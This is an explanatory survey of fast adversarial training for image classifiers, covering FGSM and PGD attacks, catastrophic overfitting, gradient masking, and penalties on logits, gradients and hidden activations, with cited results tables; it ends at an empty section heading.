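# Penalising differences in hidden activations between random and crafted perturbations to prevent catastrophic overfitting

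## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. For an image classifier, the change can be a few brightness levels per pixel, too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training, one of the most reliable defences known, generates such images while the network trains and teaches it to label them correctly. This requires a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack on the network, and strong attacks themselves take many steps.

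Single-step adversarial training, also called fast adversarial training, cuts the attack used in training to one step. It often works well at first, but partway through an ordinary run the network can lose all resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. One of many proposed remedies, the activation consistency loss of 2024, penalises differences between the network's hidden activations for an attacked image and those for the same image with random noise.

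### The attacks and their cost

An image classifier is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The first layer takes in pixels. The last outputs one score per class, called a logit, and a final formula turns the logits into probabilities. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and their outputs are hidden activations. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in this field, a layer slides small grids of weights called filters across its input. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge, and the map of its responses across the image is called a channel. ResNet-18, the 18-layer network used in most of the experiments below, has 64 channels in its early layers and 512 in its last ones.

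Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

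The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most on one image, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. The condition under the max lets no pixel change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour.

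Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for a deep network, so everyone approximates. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full budget. For a linear model, this gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are linear enough for it to work well on them too. FGSM caused an error rate of 89.4% on one network for handwritten digits, and training against it reduced that to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2%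 and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so the effects of its pixel changes on the loss mostly cancel, while those of a crafted perturbation add up.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

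Here Π clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. PGD-50 means PGD with 50 steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand any attack that relies on gradients, and PGD became the standard attack for both training and testing.

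FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) sits between the two. It draws a random perturbation δ0 uniformly from the budget, then takes one step from there:

$$\delta = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y))\big)$$

A forward pass computes the logits from the pixels, and a backward pass carries the loss back through the layers to obtain gradients. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch of images. FGSM training needs two pairs, one for the attack and one for the weight update. The random start adds no passes, because the attack's forward pass runs on x + δ0 instead of x. PGD training with N steps needs N + 1 pairs, so ten steps need eleven. Running time follows these counts only loosely. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured 1,996 seconds for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 6,954 seconds for PGD training.

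### The random start of 2020

FGSM training had a poor reputation by the late 2010s because the networks it produced tended to fail against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revisited it in *Fast is better than free* after noticing that "free" adversarial training also takes FGSM steps, yet produces networks that resist PGD. Free training carries the perturbation from one batch over to the next, so its attack rarely starts at the clean image. Wong et al. reasoned that a non-zero start might be all that mattered. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and tested each with PGD-50 using ten random restarts.

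| Attack during training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, start at the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, start at the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

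Each FGSM run took about 12 minutes, while the PGD-7 run took 69. With a shorter schedule, FGSM from a random start reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Wong and colleagues called the method as effective as PGD training. That slightly overstates their own results, in which FGSM trailed by more than four points, but the time saved was a strong reason to use it.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had already put a random step before FGSM, though a smaller one. When Wong and colleagues repeated that recipe on handwritten digits with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed outright. Their own recipe, with a wider random start and a longer FGSM step, gave 86.21% with a standard deviation under one point.

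Both networks with zero robust accuracy in the table were reasonably robust for part of training and then lost all their robustness, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. They also found a crude remedy, which is to measure PGD accuracy on one batch after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and stop training when it drops sharply. For the run that started at clean images, stopping early kept robust accuracy at 38.86% but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

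### One run, close up

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) documents a typical collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. For about twenty epochs, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single-step attack was nearly as damaging as the multi-step one. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Such networks reach about the same accuracy on clean images, so the FGSM perturbations had become almost harmless, and the network was in effect training on clean images from then on.

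The training loss does not reveal the collapse, because it only measures the attack used in training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a similar network every 25 batches and found that the collapse took 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose during that time. Pan's working definition of collapse is that PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

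### How a network defeats a one-step attack

Single-step training does not solve the min-max problem above. It replaces the inner maximum with whatever FGSM returns, and FGSM's output depends on the network's own weights. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a flexible network can therefore reach a low training loss in two quite different ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much. Or it can arrive at weights for which FGSM finds poor perturbations:

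$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

They called the latter a degenerate minimum. Plain gradient descent has no reason to avoid it.

Curvature in the loss surface makes this collapse possible. FGSM treats the loss around an image as a plane, computes the slope at one point and takes a single step to a far corner of the permitted box. If the surface bends sharply, that slope is a bad guide to the loss farther away. The loss may be low at the image, peak halfway along FGSM's path and fall again by the end, so that FGSM's full-size step misses the peak while PGD's short steps find it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports this shape in collapsed networks, with the highest loss in the middle of the perturbation budget. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021)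 found that, as a result, small perturbations can do more harm than large ones.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer point to effective attacks, so the network looks more robust than it is. Tramèr and colleagues found it in a large network for ImageNet (a dataset of everyday photographs in a thousand classes) that its developers had trained on a one-step relative of FGSM. One-step perturbations computed on that network caused 26.6% errors, but perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%, so an attacker with full access to the weights did worse than one without. A flat loss surface could not explain this, because the defended network's gradients were on average larger than those of an ordinary network.

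Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending by computing the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. A value of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they are almost perpendicular. In the CIFAR-10 run above, this gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. It had started at 0.85 with random initial weights, which helps to explain why FGSM training works at first, because an untrained network is close to linear at this scale.

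The same researchers then reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. After the collapse, one filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. Setting that filter to zero brought gradient alignment back from 0.08 to 0.71, so one filter was enough to make the loss surface strongly curved. They looked for similar filters in deep networks but could not identify any.

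### Where the random start fails

A random start does not remove the degenerate minimum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255 and found that, on CIFAR-10, the random start moved the point of failure only from just above 6/255 to just above 9/255. At 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. At 16/255 it was zero for all five random seeds, while PGD-10 training reached 33.24%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, FGSM-RS already failed at 8/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, the random start did worse than plain FGSM, with robust accuracy of 0.1% against 20.6%, though that comparison rests on single runs.

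Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding variety to the perturbations. FGSM from a clean image moves every pixel by exactly plus or minus ε, and they supposed that the network learned to resist only those values and nothing in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations pushed out to exactly plus or minus ε at every pixel. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety of that kind is not necessary. They argued instead that the random start helps because, after clipping, it makes the perturbation smaller on average, and a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a short distance. At ε = 8/255, the recommended FGSM-RS settings give perturbations about as long as those of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that step and no randomness reached 45.35% with early stopping,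 compared with 45.60% for the random start.

The size explanation is incomplete, although it fits those experiments. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) drew the initial noise from twice the budget and removed the clipping. This makes perturbations longer than those of FGSM-RS, yet training did not collapse even at large budgets, so noise evidently does something besides shortening the step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had meanwhile targeted the curvature directly with GradAlign, a penalty on gradient misalignment.

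Even 8/255 is near the largest perturbation size at which FGSM-RS works. De Jorge and colleagues saw it fail at that size on CIFAR-10. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, its robust accuracy averaged 43.09% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. The benchmark keeps the best checkpoint of each run, which hides part of any collapse. Still, single-step training can be as effective as PGD and faster, as Wong and colleagues claimed. The best single-step methods in the benchmark reach about 50% robust accuracy, level with the strongest PGD baseline, in less than half its training time.

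### Measuring what is left

Those benchmark figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are refined versions of PGD, one searches for the nearest input that changes the network's answer, and one, the Square attack, uses no gradients and so does not need them to be informative. Gradient masking makes such a set necessary. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 plunged, so a test using only the weak attack would have recorded an improvement. Longer PGD attacks can also overstate robustness. SSAT, a method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, scored 51.46% under PGD-50 but 38.33% under AutoAttack. The gap is smaller for networks without masking. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM-RS networks scored 45.10% under PGD-50 and 42.80% under AutoAttack.

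Robust accuracy can also fall without catastrophic overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) described a slower decline, called robust overfitting, that affects PGD training too. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The network kept improving on attacked training images, as in ordinary overfitting, whereas catastrophic overfitting wipes out PGD accuracy on both training and test images. Preventing one does not prevent the other. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, but robust test accuracy still fell slightly as training went on.

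## Penalties on outputs and gradients, 2018 to 2022

The loss in single-step training sees one perturbed copy of each image, the one that FGSM found, so it stays low even when the network has merely made FGSM ineffective. Between 2018 and 2022 several groups brought in a second copy of the same image, with a different perturbation or none, and penalised the network for treating the two copies differently. Their losses share a general form:

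$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda \, D\big(h(x+\delta_1),\, h(x+\delta_2)\big)$$

h is the quantity the penalty compares, such as the logits or the input gradient. D measures the distance between the two values of h, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that distance counts. The penalty should be small for a robust network anyway, because no perturbation within the budget changes its outputs much.

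### Adversarial logit pairing

The idea came from multi-step training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks on a mix of clean images and PGD examples and penalised the distance between the logits for each clean image and those for its attacked version. Ordinary adversarial training gives both versions the same label, but its loss does not otherwise link them. On ImageNet at 16/255, the penalty raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9% under attacks of at most ten steps. Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released network and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The loss surface around some test images had become bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from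 other, unreleased networks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) reported slightly more favourable results for logit pairing in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, pairing raised accuracy under their strongest PGD attack from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the training images were adversarial, but did not help when all of them were. Logit squeezing, a related method that needs less computation and only penalises large logits, had 27.0% accuracy against a ten-step attack but 1.7% against 400 steps with 100 restarts. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that pairing also works mostly by making the network less confident on clean images. An output penalty can therefore cause gradient masking, and high accuracy against a short PGD attack is weak evidence of robustness for any of the methods below.

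### Logits that drift apart

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, brought the comparison of logits to FGSM training. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a much larger relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and kept track of its logits for three attacked versions of the same images. One version came from plain FGSM. Another came from iterative FGSM (IFGSM), which repeats the step at a smaller size. The last came from the random-start attack of Tramèr and colleagues, here called RFGSM, which spends a small part α of the budget on noise and the rest on the gradient step:

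$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big), \qquad x_{\mathrm{RFGSM}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Early in training, the logits for FGSM examples were close to those for the other two kinds, but both distances began to grow after roughly 8,000 iterations. The loss changed in a similar way. At iteration 4,000, FGSM and PGD raised it by similar amounts at 8/255, but by iteration 60,000 PGD raised it far more than FGSM did, a sign of gradient masking. In a network trained on PGD examples, the distances stayed small throughout.

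FGSM and RFGSM diverge when the loss surface curves. While the loss is nearly linear, its gradients at the clean image and at the noisy copy have the same sign at most pixels, so the two attacks end at nearly the same place. Once the surface bends, a little noise flips many of those signs. The attacks then end at quite different corners of the permitted box, where the network's outputs may differ. Comparing the two one-step attacks is therefore enough to reveal gradient masking without running a multi-step attack.

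Vivek and Babu turned each of the two distances into a penalty. With g for the logits, m for the number of images in a batch and k for the number of images that also receive the multi-step attack, the loss they named SAT-R1 is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x^i_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y^i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\|g(x^j_{\mathrm{FGSM}})-g(x^j_{\mathrm{IFGSM}})\big\|_2^2$$

and SAT-R2 replaces the multi-step example with the random-start one, for every image in the batch:

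$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x^i_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y^i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\|g(x^j_{\mathrm{FGSM}})-g(x^j_{\mathrm{RFGSM}})\big\|_2^2$$

SAT-R1 needed a multi-step attack on only one image per batch (k = 1). The penalty weight on CIFAR-10 was 0.2 for SAT-R1 and 25 for SAT-R2. Two one-step attacks probably give more similar logits than a one-step and a multi-step attack do, which would explain why SAT-R2 needs the larger weight. The SAT-R2 weight was only 5 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 3 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so someone applying the method to new data would have to search for a suitable weight.

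A third loss, SAT-R3, uses the average loss under FGSM rather than the logits. It compares this average at a small and a large perturbation budget, and penalises the network when the average at the small budget is nearly as high as at the large one, or higher. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were as follows.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
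| FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.01% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 86.30% | 53.96% | 47.92% |
| SAT-R1 | 84.68% | 56.85% | 46.81% |
| SAT-R2 | 83.51% | 56.38% | 49.07% |
| SAT-R3 | 80.95% | 50.63% | 40.13% |

SAT-R2 scored 1.15 points higher than PGD training, but this is a tie at best, because its results had a standard deviation of 1.14 points and its clean accuracy was almost three points lower. On the ImageNet subset, it scored lower than PGD training both under PGD attack (30.35% against 33.72%) and on clean images (61.56% against 68.18%). Plain FGSM training reached only 2.84% under PGD attack on that subset, so the penalty recovered most of the robustness that PGD training provides.

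The history of logit pairing raises the worry that these networks only look robust. In Vivek and Babu's checks, accuracy levelled off as they gave PGD more steps, and it fell to zero at very large budgets, as it should. Attacks computed on other networks also did less harm than attacks computed on the defended network itself. The plain FGSM network fails this last check. It classified 98.54% of its own FGSM examples correctly, but only 78.70% of those computed on an undefended network of a different design. The checks rule out crude gradient masking, but they do not include AutoAttack.

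Another possible explanation is that the extra attacked images helped simply as extra training data. To test this, Vivek and Babu trained on MNIST with both FGSM and RFGSM examples in the classification loss and set λ to zero. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 33.41%, compared with 90.03% with the penalty. Training on RFGSM examples alone gave 28.76%. In the same test for SAT-R1, accuracy was 0.97% without the penalty and 88.76% with it, and without the penalty at least 40% of each batch had to be multi-step examples before the network became robust. So on MNIST the gain in robustness comes from comparing the logits. They did not run this ablation on CIFAR-10, the source of most of the evidence on catastrophic overfitting.

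SAT-R2 compares two crafted examples rather than a random perturbation with a crafted one. RFGSM does add random noise, but it then takes a gradient step. Each example requires computing its own input gradient.

### Aligning gradients

If masking comes from gradients that change direction within the budget, a penalty can act on the gradients themselves. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with GradAlign, which they add to the FGSM training loss with weight λ:

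$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta\sim\mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The noise η is drawn uniformly from the perturbation budget, with no gradient step afterwards. The cosine is the gradient alignment that fell sharply in the CIFAR-10 run, so the penalty is small in a network without catastrophic overfitting and close to one after it sets in.

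However, GradAlign needs double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Its penalty Ω depends on input gradients, which come from a backward pass, so reducing Ω requires differentiating through that pass. This involves mixed second derivatives of the loss with respect to pixels and weights. A penalty on logits avoids double backpropagation because logits come directly from the forward pass.

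GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in settings where the random start had not. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 models trained without early stopping, evaluated against PGD-50 with ten restarts and averaged over five seeds.

| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
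| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign networks had robust accuracies of 44.54% and 20.56%. On SVHN at 8/255, robust accuracy was 42.08%, compared with zero for FGSM-RS, but PGD-10 training did ten points better. Training did not collapse even at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, although the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly. GradAlign keeps FGSM training from collapsing but adds little robustness beyond that. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, where FGSM training did not collapse anyway, it made practically no difference.

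The penalty works across a fairly wide range of weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a weight of 0.2 for a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 2 for 16/255. At 16/255, weights from 0.25 to 4 kept robust accuracy at 26% or more. With smaller weights, training collapsed for some seeds but not others.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried two older gradient penalties with FGSM training. One penalises the squared length of the input gradient. The other, CURE, is a curvature penalty on the squared distance between the gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM example. Both penalties, like GradAlign, prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255 the length penalty averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so it failed in some runs, while CURE was stable at 25.38%, noticeably below GradAlign. They attribute GradAlign's advantage to the cosine, which depends only on the gradients'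 direction.

In another test in the GradAlign paper, replacing the random point with the FGSM point hardly changed the results. So for gradients, it seems to matter little whether the second point is random or crafted, as long as it lies some distance from the input and within the perturbation budget. The paper ends with the hope that someone will find a way to stabilise gradients under random noise without double backpropagation.

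### One PGD example per batch

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) again examined logits in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured the distance between the logits for FGSM and PGD-7 examples. The distance rose sharply around epoch 30 with plain FGSM training and around epoch 180 when FGSM used a random start. Accuracy under PGD collapsed at the same time in both cases. The distance stayed level during PGD-7 training.

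Their interpretation is that the network learns a function that fits FGSM examples and is arbitrary everywhere else. The curves are consistent with this, but the gap and the collapse appear together, so the curves cannot show which causes the other. Regardless of the cause, a network that classifies FGSM examples correctly and misclassifies PGD examples must have different logits for the two kinds of example.

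Their remedy, FGSMPR, adds this term to the FGSM loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x^i_{\mathrm{FGSM}})-f(x^i_{\mathrm{PGD}})\big\|_2$$

Here f gives the logits, and m is the number of images that receive a PGD attack. Xie and colleagues set m to 1 and used three PGD steps, with λ at 0.1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They used the PGD example only in the penalty, not in the classification loss. The method is the same as SAT-R1 except for its shorter attack and unsquared distance, but they credit adversarial logit pairing for the idea.

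| Training method | MNIST, PGD-40 | CIFAR-10, PGD-50 | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 11.19% | 0.32% | 90.33% |
| FGSMPR | 90.83% | 47.19% | 83.31% |
| PGD training | 92.52% | 47.99% | 84.75% |

All attacks had ten restarts, and PGD training used 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. FGSMPR comes within two points of PGD training on both datasets, a useful second confirmation of Vivek and Babu's finding. The comparison with GradAlign is less reliable, because Xie and colleagues report 32.50% for GradAlign on CIFAR-10, about fifteen points below the figure from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who saw only a slight decline with longer training. A poorly matched setting for GradAlign seems a more likely explanation for the gap than a real weakness of that size.

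One image in a batch is enough, plausibly because the collapse affects most images at once, as the near-zero accuracies show. Almost any image would then reveal it, and because the network uses the same weights for every image, a correction computed on one applies to the rest. Before the collapse, the penalty is small and has little effect.

### The start and the end of one attack

Each penalty so far needs something that FGSM-RS does not compute, whether a further attack or a second derivative. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, compared two points that a single-step attack passes through anyway, its starting point and its end point:

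$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\mathrm{adv}}, y) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta_{\mathrm{adv}})-f(x+\delta_{\mathrm{pgi}})\big\|_2^2$$

Here, δ_pgi is the starting perturbation, δ_adv is the perturbation FGSM reaches in one step from δ_pgi, and f is the network's output. The penalty weight is 10. Jia and colleagues wanted the penalty to make f smoother around each image.

Their main method, FGSM-PGI, starts from a "prior" perturbation left over from earlier training, so the starting point is already crafted. In an ablation, they also applied the penalty to ordinary FGSM-RS, which starts from fresh uniform noise. There, the penalty ties the outputs under the random perturbation δ0 to the outputs under the crafted perturbation δ computed from it. The activation consistency loss of 2024 compares the same pair at a hidden layer, so this ablation is its closest forerunner among output penalties. The ablation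 gave these results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs at 8/255.

| Start of the attack | Penalty | PGD-50, best checkpoint | PGD-50, last checkpoint | AutoAttack, last | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 41.26% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 83.82% |
| Random | yes | 50.63% | 50.63% | 46.80% | 84.41% |
| Stored, with momentum | no | 46.71% | 45.69% | 43.26% | 86.61% |
| Stored, with momentum | yes | 54.17% | 54.17% | 49.00% | 81.72% |

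With the random start, the network collapsed completely without the penalty but was at its best at the end of training with it. A stored start also prevented the collapse without any penalty, with robust accuracy peaking at 46.71% and ending a point lower. Combining the stored start with the penalty gave the highest figures, though once the penalty was in place, replacing noise with a stored start added only 2.2 points under AutoAttack. Jia and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no spread over seeds. All their CIFAR-10 attacks stay at 8/255, so the ablation doesn't show whether an output penalty still works at 12/255 or 16/255.

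Jia and colleagues tested the penalty with three kinds of stored starting perturbation. In each case, it raised the best accuracy by about 7.4 points under PGD-50 but by only 4 to 5 points under AutoAttack. Part of the gain is therefore specific to PGD, which slightly resembles the problem with logit pairing. Most of the gain survives AutoAttack, however, unlike the gains from logit squeezing and the released logit-pairing network under stronger attacks.

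### Stored perturbations and FGSM-MEP

The stored starts came from an observation about the attacks during training. Jia and colleagues recorded how often the training examples fooled the network, and saw this success rate plunge around epoch 20 with plain FGSM and around epoch 74 with a random start, along with robust accuracy. Training on two-step PGD showed no such drop in 110 epochs. Two-step PGD amounts to FGSM from a start that is already adversarial, so they looked for an adversarial start that costs no extra gradient. (It is no guarantee at larger budgets: Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step PGD networks averaged 9.92% at 16/255, with some runs collapsing.)

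Earlier training supplies such starts for free. FGSM-BP begins from the perturbations of the previous batch, which belong to other images, much as Wong and colleagues had done in one of their experiments. FGSM-EP begins from the perturbation that the same image received in the previous epoch. FGSM-MEP, the momentum variant, keeps a running record of each image's gradients over all epochs. In epoch t it starts from a stored perturbation η_t and computes

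$$g_c = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta_t, y)\big), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + g_c$$

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\eta_t + \alpha\, g_c\big), \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\eta_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The current signed gradient g_c produces the training perturbation δ. The momentum g, in which older gradients fade by a factor μ per epoch, produces the starting perturbation for the next epoch. This is meant to make the starting perturbation reflect an image's whole gradient history instead of one noisy gradient.

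With the published setting of μ = 0.3, however, these formulas do not achieve that. Each entry of g_c is plus or minus one, and the older terms add up to at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the sign of g always equals g_c. The next start is then the current perturbation, which makes FGSM-MEP the same as FGSM-EP. Yet Jia and colleagues report different accuracies for the two under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, 49.00% against 47.94%. Either their code differs from the formulas or the gap is variation between runs.

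Their theoretical argument for stored starts is also shaky. They bound the length of the perturbation and infer faster convergence than with random noise, but they assume that the attack ends within a Euclidean distance ε of its start. Before clipping, a signed step of size α changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by α, which moves the image a distance of about 55α. The assumption will therefore rarely hold at ordinary step sizes.

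The measured results are better than the theory. FGSM-MEP with the penalty matched the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (49.00% against 48.68% at the best checkpoints) and CIFAR-100 (25.67% against 25.48%), and exceeded it on Tiny ImageNet (17.56% against 16.00%). The main practical limit of FGSM-MEP is memory, because it stores a perturbation and a momentum term for every training image. Jia and colleagues so used FGSM-BP instead for full ImageNet, where it kept 14.33% accuracy under PGD-50 at 8/255, while FGSM-RS dropped to zero.

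In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used FGSM-MEP as the baseline for their experiments on hidden activations. They found training stable at 8/255, so they trained at 12/255 to make sure that the collapse would occur. They describe the starting perturbation in their own loss as uniformly random, whereas FGSM-MEP, as Jia and colleagues define it, starts from a stored perturbation shaped by earlier gradient steps.

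## First penalties on hidden features, 2017 to 2023

A CIFAR-10 classifier computes tens of thousands of hidden activations from each image before reducing them to ten logits, so two versions of an image can have similar logits even when their activations in earlier layers are quite different. Xie and colleagues attributed catastrophic overfitting to a failure to learn robust internal representations, but their penalty applied only to the logits. Penalties on hidden layers already existed by then, but they were used for other purposes.

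### Matching features, at first for interpretability

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, examined whether channels that seem to detect objects really do. One channel in the convolutional network VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among adversarial images, it did not respond to actual birds, but it did respond to various other objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, so it followed the predicted class rather than the content of the image.

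As a remedy, they trained ImageNet networks on clean and attacked images together, with an extra term that they called a consistent loss:

$$\alpha L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x^*,y) + \beta\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\big\|_2^2$$

Here x* is the attacked image, φ gives the activations of the last convolutional layer, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The attack took ten FGSM-like steps towards a chosen wrong class. Dong and colleagues argued that labels smooth only the mapping from images to outputs, so the mapping from images to hidden features needs its own term.

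In an ordinary ResNet-18, the features of attacked images were 1.34 times as far from those of real images in the same class as the real images' features were from one another. Training with the consistent loss reduced this ratio to 0.98. Robustness improved modestly, with accuracy under FGSM rising from 4.38% to 20.67% at a budget of 1/255 but reaching only 3.63% at 5/255. These figures combine the effects of the feature penalty and adversarial training, because the comparison was with ordinary networks.

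In a shorter paper under the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) switched to plain FGSM, which turned the method into single-step adversarial training with a feature penalty. They noted that the penalty should strictly have its own attack, which pushes the features as far apart as possible, but for simplicity they used the FGSM example for both terms. Neither paper reports the retrained networks' accuracy under PGD attacks, so neither could have revealed catastrophic overfitting.

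Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, used a similar penalty to improve robustness. They trained a small residual network on five-step PGD examples from CIFAR-10 and penalised the distance between clean and attacked features just before the final layer. This is stricter than logit pairing because the final layer is linear, so similar features always give similar logits, but quite different features can too. Accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 38.76% to 43.73%, and clean accuracy fell by about a percentage point.

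The gain was smaller, 2.9 points, when the attack maximised a different loss. It disappeared when attacks were computed on a separately trained copy of the network (56.28% with the penalty, 56.44% without), so some of the improvement may come from less informative gradients. Severe gradient masking is unlikely, because attacks using the network's own gradients were still far more effective than the transferred ones. The network was trained on multi-step attacks, so the experiment does not show whether a feature penalty can prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training.

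### Attacking the hidden layers

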